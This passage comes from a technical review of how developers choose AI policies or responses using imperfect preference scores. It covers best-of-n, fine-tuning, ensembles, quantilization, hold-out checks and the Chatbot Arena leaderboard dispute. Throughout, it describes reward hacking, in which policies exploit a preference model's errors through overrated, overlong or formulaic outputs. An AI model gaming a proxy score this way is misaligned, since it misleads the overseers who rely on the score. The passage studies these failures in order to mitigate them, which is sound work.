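The size of the gap depends heavily on the judge, because a judge that resembles the score behind one method tends to favour that method. In the first human check, best-of-16 was behind by 5.5 points. On the same images, the gap was about twice as large when measured with a detector similar to the training reward, and there was no gap when measured with a vision-language model similar to the picker. The detector missed more of the original model's correct images, and the vision-language model accepted more of the picker's mistakes.

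Fine-tuning adds compute once, during training, while best-of-n adds it to every request. Best-of-16 uses about 16 times as much compute per request as generating a single image. Bhatnagar estimates that 1,000 GPU-hours of fine-tuning would use less total compute than best-of-16 after about 134,000 requests. A developer with fewer requests may prefer best-of-n even where fine-tuning is more accurate.

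### A linear model of the three searches

A simple model, with numbers chosen only for illustration, shows when staying inside a family of policies should help. Any change to the starting policy is a vector x with 10,000 components and a length of at most 1. The true value of the change is w·x, where w has length 1. The preference model adds an error e·x, where e also has length 1 and points in a random direction, so the proxy score is (w + e)·x. In so many dimensions, e is almost exactly at right angles to w, so w + e has a length of about √2.

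Fine-tuning can reach any x, so it moves straight along w + e. This gives a proxy score of √2 (about 1.41) and a true value of 1/√2 (about 0.71).

A latent family with 100 components can vary in only 100 of the 10,000 dimensions. If these dimensions are random, they contain a hundredth of the squared length of w and of e, so the parts of w and e within them are a tenth as long as the full vectors. The best proxy score and its true value shrink by the same factor.

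For the best of 1,000 random policies, each x is a random vector of length 1. Its component along w + e has a standard deviation of 0.01, and the largest of the 1,000 components averages 3.24 times that. Multiplying this largest component by √2 gives the proxy score, half of which is true value.

| Search | True value | Proxy score | Share of the proxy score that is error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,000 random policies | 0.023 | 0.046 | 50% |
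| Latent family with 100 components | 0.071 | 0.141 | 50% |
| Free weights | 0.71 | 1.41 | 50% |

Fine-tuning with free weights gains about 30 times as much true value as picking the best of 1,000 policies, but the proxy score also overstates that value by about 30 times as much. If the developer stops all three searches at a proxy score of 0.046, each has a true value of 0.023. Restricting the search therefore limits how high the proxy score can go, but doesn't improve the true value at a given score.

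Restricting search to the latent family helps when the score is less accurate outside it. Suppose people compared only behaviours from the latent family. The error inside the family stays the same, but the full error vector now has length 3. Fine-tuning then reaches a proxy score of 3.16 with a true value of 0.32, so 90% of the score is error. If fine-tuning stops at 0.141, the highest score in the latent family, the true value is 0.014, a fifth of what latent search gets for the same score.

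Even so, fine-tuning that runs to the end has a higher true value than the latent family, 0.32 compared with 0.071. In this model, the latent family would have the higher true value only if the error vector were longer than 14. Restricting the search to the latent family makes the score more trustworthy but gives up most of the possible improvement.

That disadvantage nearly disappears if pretraining has made the family's policies differ in ways people care about. Suppose the 100 latent dimensions contain half of the squared length of w but still only a hundredth of the squared length of e. Latent search then reaches a true value of 0.70, almost as much as free weights did with the original error, and only 2% of its proxy score is error. Again, relative to the true differences between policies, the score is less accurate outside the family.

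True value never falls in this model, because both quantities are linear. The model covers only the early gap between proxy and true value, which Gao and colleagues attribute to ordinary noise. If the error grows faster than linearly outside the family, free weights can end up worse than they started.

The experiments fit this picture reasonably well. Fine-tuning did badly on learned aesthetic and preference scores, which are probably least reliable for images unlike the ones people rated. It did very well on Bhatnagar's prompts, where the detector scored images fairly accurately and the original generator placed objects poorly.

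### The methods side by side

In the table, d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues fitted the two formulas to language models, and α and β have different values for each method.

| Method | What it searches | Cost | How true value changes with harder search | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy selection from a list | N trained policies | Scoring N policies once | Rises slowly with N if errors are normal and independent; otherwise it can fall | A policy with a lucky or systematically inflated score wins |
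| Best-of-n sampling | n responses to each prompt | n responses for every request | d(α − βd) | A rare, overrated response wins once n is large |
| Latent search | Latent vectors or starting noises of a frozen network | One search per task, or one for every output | No fitted formula; it can rise, or fall below the starting point | The search finds unusual latents, or leads the agent into unfamiliar states |
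| Gradient fine-tuning | Network weights | One training run, then normal cost per request | d(α − β ln d) | The policy learns new behaviour that the preference model overrates, and loses variety or pretrained skill |

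## Deciding how hard to search, and correcting the score for doubt

A developer can limit overoptimization by searching less or by penalizing candidates whose scores are uncertain. Researchers have tested most of these methods on single responses from language models, so each needs some adjustment before it suits whole policies.

### Finding the n at which true value peaks

Aouad and colleagues advise letting the KL divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which gives a rate of growth but no particular n. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) calculate n from a sample of true values with an algorithm they call HedgeTune.

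As before, let Q(u) be the average true value of responses at rank u, so that best-of-n has an average true value of ∫ Q(u) · n · uⁿ⁻¹ du. At a peak, the slope with respect to n is zero, which gives the condition

∫ Q(u) · (1 + n ln u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0, with u running from 0 to 1.

The factor 1 + n ln u is positive above rank e^(−1/n) and negative below it. With n = 16, the dividing rank is 0.94, so slightly increasing n moves probability from responses below the 94th percentile to those above it. True value stops rising when the responses that gain probability are no better, on average, than those that lose it.

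HedgeTune also handles soft best-of-n, which draws n responses and picks one at random, favouring high scores by an adjustable amount. The developer should increase that amount only until score and true value have zero covariance among the responses the method returns, meaning that a higher score no longer goes with a higher true value.

The algorithm needs both a proxy score and a true value for every response in its sample, which Khalaf and colleagues call a main limitation. They suggest calibrating once, with a language-model judge or a stronger preference model that would cost too much to run on every request. The resulting n is the best one according to that model, so it reflects the model's errors. Assessing a large n also requires a large sample. With n = 1,000, about 63% of winners come from the top 0.1% of responses, and a random sample of 1,000 responses contains only about one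 of those.

Khalaf and colleagues prove that true value has at most one turning point as n grows, but they state the result too broadly, for any bounded true value. It holds under Gui and colleagues' condition that Q itself rises to a single peak and then declines, but can fail without it. For example, if responses are good when they rank between the 50th and 80th percentiles or in the top 1%, and bad otherwise, the share of good winners is 42% at n = 3, falls to about 18% near n = 15, and reaches 63% at n = 100. A solver that stopped at the first root would return n = 3.

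In the main experiment, a 1.4-billion-parameter model wrote 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts, and a gold model supplied the true values. Where true value rose and then fell with more search, HedgeTune found the peak. For proxies that always conflicted with the gold model, the best setting was not to search. In a second, artificial test, the proxy was exact except among the top 5% of responses, where a higher score meant a lower true value. From about n = 50, tuned soft best-of-n achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n.

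For whole policies, u becomes a policy's rank in the family and n the number of policies scored. A developer who has measured the true value of every policy in a family can deploy the best one, so calibration is useful only if the developer reuses the result. A team that picks a checkpoint from every training run could measure all the true values in one run and apply the resulting n to later runs, as long as the scoring errors stay similar.

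### Choosing by lower confidence bound

A developer can subtract a margin from each policy's score instead of searching less. The margin is larger where there is less evidence. The adjusted score is called a lower confidence bound, and the developer picks the policy with the highest one.

Suppose people compare each of the policies A to E with the same reference policy, and a policy's score is the percentage of comparisons it wins. Its true value is the percentage it would win over unlimited comparisons. A win rate p measured on m comparisons has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/m). C won 19 of 26 comparisons, so its standard error is √(0.73 · 0.27/26), or 8.7 percentage points.

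| Policy | Wins / comparisons | Score | Standard error | Score minus two standard errors | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 59 / 100 | 59 | 4.9 | 49 | 62 |
| B | 272 / 400 | 68 | 2.3 | 63 | 70 |
| C | 19 / 26 | 73 | 8.7 | 56 | 66 |
| D | 28 / 50 | 56 | 7.0 | 42 | 55 |
| E | 122 / 200 | 61 | 3.4 | 54 | 64 |

C has the highest score, but B has the highest lower bound, so the rule deploys B and gains 4 points of true value. Any margin above 0.8 standard errors would put B ahead.

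The rule helps only because the policies have unequal numbers of comparisons. If people had compared all five equally often, the standard errors would be almost the same and C would usually still win. The margin also accounts only for sampling error, so it does not protect against systematic errors in the judgements.

Using the lower bound has a drawback too, because it favours policies that people have already compared many times. A new policy that wins 16 of its first 20 comparisons has a score of 80 but a lower bound of 62, so it ranks below B even if its true score is 80.

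A preference model gives a score without a standard error, so the developer needs another way to estimate doubt. Two possible measures are how unfamiliar a behaviour is and how much several preference models disagree about it.

### Penalizing unfamiliar behaviour

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measure unfamiliarity by prediction error. They take the internal features that a preference model computes for ordinary responses and train a small second network to predict them. The second network predicts well on responses like those it was trained on and badly on unusual ones. The adjusted score is

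r(x, y) − λ · ‖predicted features − actual features‖²,

and best-of-n then picks the response with the highest adjusted score. The method reverses a technique from reinforcement learning, where agents explore by seeking out states with a high prediction error.

A developer rarely has the preference model's original training data, so Yu and colleagues trained the predictor only on the language model's own responses to mathematics questions from GSM8K. They then tested the method with up to 512 responses per question on GSM8K, the harder MATH-500, and BigBench-Hard, which isn't limited to mathematics. The table shows accuracy at the best n and at n = 512.

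| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference score | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Score with penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty removed most of the fall on GSM8K. On the other two tasks, choosing responses by familiarity alone worked better than combining familiarity with the preference score. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the preference model being unreliable on these harder problems. If so, the penalty is useful mainly because typical answers are correct more often than the ones this model prefers, and the results are little evidence of how the penalty would work with a better model.

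Familiarity may also be a proxy for something simpler, such as correct formatting. In one of the researchers' examples, the answer that the preference model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and not in the requested format. The penalty moved it to 996th place. The researchers think it probably looked unfamiliar because it lacked the requested format, which a program could check directly.

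The choice of features matters a great deal. When Yu and colleagues replaced the preference model's features with those of a random network, accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512 never exceeded 75%, compared with 81% for their own version. Larger predictors had about half the prediction error of the small ones but gave slightly lower final accuracy, perhaps because they also predicted the features of unusual responses well.

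For whole policies, the developer would average the prediction error over many episodes. The penalty would lower the score of a policy that leads a robot into states nobody compared, which Sikchi and colleagues suspected was happening in their latent search. It should matter less for a short list whose members all appear in the comparisons, since none of them is very unfamiliar. It could also do harm in a varied family, where the best policy may be the one that behaves least like the rest.

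### Asking several preference models

If several preference models make different mistakes, a response that one model scores too high may not score too high on the others. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five preference models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They combined the models' scores by taking the mean, taking the lowest score, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. A larger gold model supplied the labels and the true values, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

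With up to 12,500 responses per prompt, neither the lowest score nor the variance penalty led to any overoptimization, but the plain mean did when the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. With these labels, the ensembles' final true values were up to about 75% higher than the average for single models. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization but needed a small KL penalty to prevent it. A single preference model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which removed much of the gain.

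*Helping or Herding?* (2023) reached a less favourable conclusion using human comparisons. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then turned each into five preference models. All 25 had similar accuracy on ordinary test pairs, but two models from different pretraining runs chose different winners among 16 responses more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run tended to overrate the same responses.

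Ensembles drawn from different pretraining runs therefore worked better than ensembles drawn from one run, and both beat single models, but neither removed the problem. Policies trained to write factual summaries made them too short, those trained for summary quality made them too long, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats. All members of an ensemble gave these outputs high scores, so there was no disagreement to penalize.

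Combining scores also requires the models to share a zero point. Otherwise, the lowest or the median of five Bradley–Terry scores is meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

If the errors of k preference models each have variance e² and every pair has correlation ρ, the error of their mean has variance e² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k). The table uses this variance in the formula for a family of policies to show how much shared errors matter when choosing the best of 1,000 policies with s = e = 1.

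| Preference models | Correlation of errors | Overstatement | Winner's true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.59 | 2.96 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.54 | 2.56 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 2.15 | 2.34 |
| Unlimited | 0.5 | 1.32 | 2.65 |

With a correlation of 0.5, five models provide most of the benefit that any number could. Models trained from different starting points help more than extra copies.

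Newer work has mostly reduced the computing resources that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles whose members share one network and differ only in their final layer, and others that add a small set of trainable weights for each member. It cites a comparison in which the added weights protected better against reward hacking. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten final layers on one shared 2-billion-parameter model, with 20,480 trainable parameters in total, and their scores for the same responses still differed noticeably. But members that share a network also share its pretraining, which Eisenstein and colleagues found to be a source of shared errors.

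Disagreement among preference models may be a poor measure of their error. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), which analyses how best-of-n amplifies the errors that survive averaging, cites an earlier finding that an ensemble's estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to its actual error. It also cites recent evidence that large models from different families fail in similar ways, so even preference models from different developers may not make independent errors.

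Ensembles suit policy selection in one respect, because the developer runs the extra models only when selecting a policy, not at every request. But the errors that affect policy selection are mostly systematic, and an ensemble's members are likely to share them.

### Capping how much more likely a response can become

Best-of-n can make a response up to n times as likely as it was under the original model. If the preference model overrates a few rare responses, best-of-n can therefore select them more often as n grows. To limit this, some methods cap the increase in likelihood at a fixed multiple, however many responses the developer draws.

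#### Inference-time pessimism

A 2025 analysis shows how much best-of-n can lose without a cap on n. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the preference model has a root-mean-square error of ε on the original model's responses. The developer wants to match a better policy π*. The coverage coefficient C is how many times more likely π* is than the original model to produce a response, averaged over π*'s responses. If π* draws evenly from the best 10% of responses, C is 10.

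Ignoring constants and logarithms, best-of-n falls short of π* by at most

C/n + ε√n.

The C/n term covers the risk that n draws include no response as good as π*'s. The ε√n term covers errors in the score, which selection can magnify by up to √n. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the sum is close to its lowest at n = 100, where each term is 0.1. At n = 10,000 the error term reaches 1, so the guarantee is useless. In some constructed cases, the loss does grow this way.

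The proposed alternative, inference-time pessimism, gives each response the probability

π(y) = π_ref(y) · max(0, (r(y) − t)/β),

where β sets the degree of caution and t makes the probabilities add up to 1. For example, if scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β = 0.02, then t = 0.8. Responses scoring below 0.8 never appear, those scoring 0.9 become 5 times as likely, and those scoring 1 become 10 times as likely. The KL-penalized optimum multiplies probabilities by an exponential of the score, so its largest factor can be enormous. Here the factor grows only in a straight line.

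In practice, the method draws many responses, works out t from their scores, and then goes through them, accepting each with a probability proportional to its factor, until it accepts one. With the best β, its shortfall is about ε√C, or 0.03 in the example. Once β is fixed, drawing more responses can't weaken the guarantee.

On GSM8K, the language model Phi-3-Mini generated 8,192 answers per question. With a weak preference model of 1.4 billion parameters, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single answer, while the pessimistic rule changed it by +0.9% (± 0.9). With the strongest of four preference models, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic rule by 12.4%. The comparison used the best β for the pessimistic rule but kept n at 8,192 for best-of-n instead of also choosing the best n.

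#### The case for well-tuned best-of-n

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, point out that well-tuned best-of-n mostly outperformed the more complicated pessimistic method in practice, either in quality or in the number of responses it needed. They argue that the earlier theory favoured pessimism because it measured average reward, which nobody observes when the only data are comparisons.

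They instead measure the win rate against the original model, and the preference model's error by ε_pair, the share of pairs of ordinary responses that it ranks in the wrong order. Under these definitions, no method that only draws and scores responses can beat well-tuned best-of-n by more than a logarithmic factor in the worst case. The change of measure matters because the earlier counterexamples relied on rare responses with very high true reward. Missing such a response can greatly lower the average reward but can lose at most one comparison.

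The new guarantee is weak at realistic error rates. Its error term is roughly n · ε_pair, so with 5% of pairs in the wrong order, it reaches 1 at n = 20. The guarantee is then uninformative, because a win rate can't fall by more than 1. InstructGPT's preference models mispredicted labelers' choices on about 28% of pairs, though some of those errors came from inconsistent labeling. The bound covers the worst case, where all the errors fall on the highest-scoring responses, so best-of-n may do much better than the bound guarantees.

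Whether win rate or average reward is the right measure depends on the task. For a writing assistant, the win rate is close to what the developer can observe. But a robot policy that wins 90% of comparisons by moving more smoothly and injures someone in the other 10% has a terrible average reward despite its high win rate.

#### Drawing at random from the top fraction

Under Sriraman and Block's assumptions, best-of-n can still get worse as n grows, so they propose a variant. The developer picks a cap L, draws n responses, and returns one at random from the n/L with the highest scores. Jessica Taylor proposed this rule in 2016 and called it quantilization.

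Its main attraction is a limit on harm that holds whatever is wrong with the score. With enough draws, each response in the top 1/L becomes L times as likely and all others disappear. For any cost that is never negative,

average cost under the rule ≤ L · average cost under the original model.

If one ordinary response in 10,000 is disastrous, quantilization that draws at random from the top 1% by proxy score returns a disastrous one at most 1% of the time. Best-of-100 has the same limit, because it also multiplies any response's probability by at most 100. But its winners have an average rank of 0.990, compared with 0.995 for quantilization, so quantilization achieves a higher proxy score at the same worst-case risk. It also needs more computation, because finding the top 1% accurately takes many more than 100 draws.

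How well the limit protects against bad responses depends on the original model. If 2% of that model's responses are disastrous, a cap of 50 allows the rule to return only disastrous responses. The developer also still has to choose L, which is no easier than choosing n. Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the usual method except where quality must not fall as n grows.

A developer could apply the rule to a list of 1,000 policies by deploying one of the top ten at random. If one policy on the list is disastrous, the chance of deploying it is then at most 10%, whereas a developer who always deploys the highest scorer might be certain to deploy it. With s = e = 1, choosing at random from the top ten instead of taking the highest scorer lowers the expected true value from 2.29 to about 1.9 standard deviations above the family's mean.

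However, an average over random choices is less reassuring when the developer chooses only once. Best-of-n chooses again for each prompt, so its mistakes are spread over many prompts. When the developer deploys one policy to everyone, a 10% chance of picking a disastrous policy is a 10% chance that every user gets it. Drawing a new policy from the top ten for each user would spread the risk, but if one of the ten is disastrous, about a tenth of users would get it.

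Inference-time pessimism can be applied to policies in the same way, giving higher-scoring policies a larger chance of being chosen, but its guarantee weakens as the list grows. The best policy in a list of N has a coverage coefficient of N, because always choosing it makes it N times as likely to be chosen as it would be in a random draw. For 1,000 policies, the guarantee only limits the shortfall to about 32 times ε.

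### Requiring a minimum gain

A developer who already has a working policy can also refuse to replace it unless the winner's measured gain is large enough. Hu and Tang derive the threshold. Suppose the true gains of candidates over the current policy are normally distributed with mean μ and variance s², and the measured gain adds an independent error with variance e². After observing a measured gain g, the expected true gain is

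(μ · e² + g · s²) / (s² + e²),

which is positive only if g > −μe²/s².

The threshold is 8 points when the average candidate is 2 points worse than the current policy, s is 2 points and e is 4 points. With sixteen times as many test items, e falls to 1 point and the threshold to half a point. If candidates are as likely to help as to harm, μ is zero and the developer should accept any measured gain. The threshold in a conventional significance test depends only on e, so it does not account for how good the candidates usually are.

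In Hu and Tang's runs, where a language model repeatedly rewrote its own instructions, rules like this did not beat greedy acceptance, which takes any apparent improvement. With 16 test items, a rule that estimated μ and s² from pilot runs ended 2.1 points behind greedy acceptance on average (standard error 1.1). A rule that chose the winner on half the items and confirmed it on the other half ended 1.6 points behind (standard error 1.2). A significance test at the 5% level did far worse on the question-sorting task TREC, losing 7.4 points with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger one.

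One reason may be lock-in. A rewrite already has to beat a lucky score on reused items, so adding an explicit threshold can reject real improvements. The rule also doesn't account for how an accepted rewrite affects later ones, and its estimates can be wrong. The pilot-based rule did worst on GSM8K, where its estimates came from a single run and it ended 5.7 points behind.

These objections are weaker for a one-off choice from a fixed family scored on fresh episodes. Hu and Tang found that calibrated thresholds improved isolated decisions of this kind, mainly by accepting fewer changes. If the errors are independent, the threshold doesn't depend on the size of the family. A larger family tends to produce a winner with a larger measured gain, but the expected true gain at a given measured gain stays the same.

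The errors are not fully independent, because every candidate's gain is measured against the same current policy. If that policy scores badly by chance, all the measured gains are too high. Testing the current policy on many more episodes than the candidates reduces this shared error. The developer also needs values for μ and s², which could come from the true gains measured in earlier families. e² has to include the preference model's systematic error, or the threshold will shrink towards zero as the developer scores more episodes.

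## Checking the chosen policy on fresh comparisons

To measure how good the chosen policy is, a developer needs comparisons that weren't used to choose it. The formula for the expected overstatement gives an average over many families, so the developer can't use it to work out how much of one winner's lead is luck. Limiting the search reduces the overstatement but doesn't measure how much remains.

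### The procedure and the number of comparisons

1. Before scoring any candidate, set aside a random sample of prompts and a separate group of raters.
2. Name the baseline, usually the policy already in use, and fix the number of comparisons.
3. Select the winner using only the remaining prompts and raters.
4. Have the reserved raters compare the winner with the baseline on the reserved prompts. They shouldn't know which response is which, and the responses should appear in random order.
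5. Report the winner's win rate with its 95% interval, whatever the result.

The winner's luck during selection doesn't carry over to new prompts, so its win rate on fresh comparisons is right on average. In the family of policies A to E, C won 19 of 26 comparisons with the reference policy, or 73%, although its true win rate is 66%. If C wins 264 of 400 fresh comparisons, the 95% confidence interval runs from 61% to 71%, so the developer learns that C beats the reference policy and that 73% was too high.

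This holds only if the developer tests one policy. If C does poorly and the developer then tries B and A on the same reserved prompts, keeping whichever does best, those prompts have become selection data. A developer who expects to test several policies should reserve a separate batch of prompts for each.

Using new prompts for the check probably matters more than using new raters when all the raters follow the same instructions. InstructGPT's preference models predicted the choices of new labelers nearly as accurately as those of the labelers who had supplied their training data.

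Estimating a win rate near 50% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 385 independent comparisons. With n comparisons, the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 0.98/√n, either way, and setting this equal to 0.05 gives n = (0.98/0.05)².

That is too few to show reliably that a slightly better policy is better. With 385 comparisons, the measured win rate has to reach 55% before the interval excludes 50%, and a policy with a true win rate of 55% falls short of that about half the time. Detecting it with 80% probability takes

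n = ((1.96 · 0.5 + 0.84 · √(0.55 · 0.45)) / 0.05)² ≈ 780.

Here 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 is how many standard errors above the threshold the true rate must be for the measured rate to exceed the threshold 80% of the time. Confirming a small improvement takes a very large number of comparisons.

| True win rate against the baseline | Comparisons needed for 80% power |
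|---|---|
| 60% | 190 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 51% | 19,600 |

These figures assume independent comparisons. Suppose each rater makes 20 comparisons, and any two judgements by the same rater have a correlation of 0.05. The variance is then 1 + 19 · 0.05 = 1.95 times as large, so the check requires about 1,500 comparisons instead of 780. Recruiting more raters is usually better than asking each for more judgements.

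The figures also hold only if the developer tests once, after collecting all the data. If the two policies are equally good and the developer tests for significance after each fifth of the data, stopping at the first positive result, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) develops "anytime-valid" rankings for this situation. Their error guarantee holds no matter when the developer checks the results.

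### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

The most public argument about selecting finished models by human votes concerns Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena. A user enters a prompt, sees responses from two anonymous models and votes for one. The site fits a Bradley–Terry score to the votes and multiplies it by 400/ln 10, or about 174. A 35-point lead means a 55% win rate, and a 100-point lead means 64%.

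Companies can also test unreleased models on the site under made-up names. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, identified the makers of such models by asking the models who had trained them. Between January and March 2025 they found 27 private variants from Meta, tested shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. The conference version of the paper adds that the model Meta then made public took second place. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

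Singh and colleagues argued that a company that tests many variants and publishes only the best gets an inflated score. In their simulation, the gain was about 100 points from 10 variants according to one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants according to another. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that the simulation drew scores from a normal distribution whose arbitrarily chosen variance determined the result. LMArena's own simulation, which started from real votes, gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

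#### The two calculations

Most of the gap between the two estimates disappears when they measure the same thing. Suppose first that all 50 variants are equally good. Singh and colleagues put the standard error of a score at 347.4/√n points for n votes, which is 6.3 points for 3,000 votes. They multiply this by √(2 ln 50) to get an inflation of 17.7 points. The exact expected maximum of 50 normal draws is 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, which gives 14 points, not far from LMArena's 11. Either figure would make a model that wins 50% of its votes look like one that wins about 52%.

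Now suppose the variants differ, with true scores that have a standard deviation of 20 points. Singh and colleagues calculate that the best of 50 then scores about 56 points above the average variant, and they call all of this bias. Using the exact expected maximum gives a lead of 47 points. But only about 4 of those points come from noise and the other 43 are real, because the true scores have a variance of 400 and the noise has a variance of 40. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note defending Arena, makes the same objection, arguing that the simulation mixes true differences between models with sampling noise and that helping people find the best model is part of a benchmark's job.

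LMArena is mostly right about how much the published score overstates the released model's quality, but the inflation can exceed 11 points with few votes. With 1,000 votes per variant, the standard error is 11 points, and the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 22 points too high.

Singh and colleagues also raise a fairness complaint that this arithmetic doesn't resolve. A company that gets 50 attempts gains those 43 real points, and a rival that submits one model doesn't. The leaderboard scores may then be fairly accurate for the released models but still be a poor guide to which company makes better models.

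#### The test with identical checkpoints

Singh and colleagues also submitted the same 8-billion-parameter model to the site twice without telling the organizers. One copy scored 1052 (+21/−22) and the other 1069 (+19/−23), with four other models in between. If these are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, and two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. LMArena replied that the intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company can exploit this noise by publishing the higher score, which even with only two copies is inflated by about 6 points on average.

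They then submitted two different variants of a 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 1097 (+29/−25) and 1059 (+18/−23). The 38-point gap is a little over two standard errors, so at least some of it is probably real.

#### What fresh votes do, and what Arena changed

LMArena's main defence is that voting continues after release, so the inflation fades. If the score pools old and new votes, an inflation of 11 points from 3,000 votes is still 6.6 points after 2,000 fresh votes, and takes 27,000 fresh votes to fall to about 1 point. A score based only on fresh votes would have no selection bias from the start, but after 2,000 votes its margin of error would be about 15 points either way. A developer who runs the hold-out test should also report the fresh result alone, because pooling it with the comparisons used for selection would bring back some of the bias.

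In its reply, LMArena promised that if a company had tested more than 10 models in parallel, a score would be marked as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that, from September 2025, any model tested anonymously carries a "preliminary" tag until it has "enough" fresh votes. The current policy, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets companies test several variants and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every result and to cap the number of variants, for example at three at a time, but Arena has done neither.

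The two sides also disagreed about whether the practice was secret. LMSYS (2024), the group that started the site, had published rules a year earlier for testing unreleased models and sharing the results privately. But in its reply, LMArena promised to state explicitly that companies may test multiple variants, which suggests that the earlier rules hadn't made this clear.

Even a perfect hold-out test is worth little if the developer changes the policy before deploying it. In April 2025, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 model on its site was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). People who downloaded Llama 4 got a different model. Companies that release a score early must now confirm in writing that the tested model is the one they will release.

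#### When the number of attempts is secret

An outsider usually can't run a hold-out test and doesn't know how many variants a company tried. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates how many hidden attempts there could have been with a published lead still being significant. The number depends on how similar the variants' scores are, since near-copies add few extra chances of a lucky high score. In the paper's examples, 27 variants need the same threshold as 5 to 19 independent attempts, which raises the lead required for significance from 1.64 standard errors to between 2.3 and 2.8.

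Similarity between models must be measured on the score used to rank them. In one family of fine-tuned models, individual answers had a correlation of 0.90, but the benchmark average used for ranking had a correlation of only 0.46, because most of the noise came from the smaller benchmark. Hidden attempts hardly matter for most published leads, though. Of 394 leads between neighbours on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by accuracy on automatic tests, 391 weren't statistically significant even assuming each company had tried only one model.

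### Which policies could be the best

Testing the winner against a baseline doesn't show whether another candidate was better. In the example, 400 fresh comparisons of C give no information about B, the best policy in the family. A developer who can collect fresh comparisons for every candidate can instead calculate a confidence set, a list that contains the best policy with, say, 95% probability.

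One method, multiple comparisons with the best, keeps a policy unless some rival leads it by more than a margin. The best policy can trail a rival only by chance, so the margin must cover the largest chance lead among all its rivals. For five policies with equally precise scores, the margin is about 2.16 standard errors of the difference between two scores, compared with 1.64 for a single rival.

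Suppose the fresh scores for A to E equal their true values of 62, 70, 66, 55 and 64, and each difference has a standard error of 2.5 points. The margin is then 5.4 points, so the set contains only B and C. With a quarter of the data, the standard error doubles, the margin becomes 10.8 points, and the set excludes only D.

When there are many candidates with correlated errors, the developer can compute the margin with a bootstrap. The developer redraws the prompts at random with replacement, recomputes all the differences between policies, and records the largest change in any difference from its original value. After repeating this thousands of times, the developer sets the margin at the 95th percentile of the recorded changes. Every policy gets the same redrawn prompts, so hard prompts lower all the scores together and their effect mostly cancels out of the differences.

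*The Leaderboard Lottery* (2026) applied this method to data modelled on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Depending on the task, the top-ranked model was truly the best in 0 to 58% of resamplings, and the 95% sets contained 8 to 35 models. These rankings are based on test accuracy, but a simulation of Chatbot Arena showed the same instability in rankings based on human votes.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, found a similar result on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. Two of 173 models tied for first at 79.2%. When the researchers resampled the tasks, each of the two came first about 30% of the time and the third-ranked model 26%. They also gave each model an interval of plausible ranks and put models in the same tier if all their intervals shared a rank. The top tier held 13 models.

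The same redrawing gives a corrected score without hold-out data. Xu and colleagues draw a smaller set of tasks, find the model that wins on it, and measure how far its score there exceeds its score on all 500. They average this excess over 5,000 draws and scale it down to allow for the smaller sets. For the two leaders, the correction was 0.9 points. To test the method, they ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The top score was off by 2.38 points on average before the correction and 0.73 after. The method suits a developer who has no data to spare, but it corrects the score of whichever model ranks first, so it can't show whether a particular winner was luckier than usual.

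Arena uses a simpler rule. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own, so every model with a best possible rank of one could be first. Anyone can apply this rule to published intervals, but each interval's confidence level applies only to that model, so the resulting list has no stated probability of containing the best model.

Even a large number of votes can leave the top place undecided. According to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, removing two votes out of tens of thousands changed which of two GPT-4 versions led Chatbot Arena. In both votes, one of these models had lost to a model ranked below 40th. When a confidence set is large, it makes sense to choose within it by cost, speed or safety record, since the preference data can't establish which member is best.

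### Faults that survive fresh data

Fresh comparisons correct for luck in the original selection, but not for errors that recur in the fresh data, which commonly happens in two ways.

#### A model that is wrong in the same way twice

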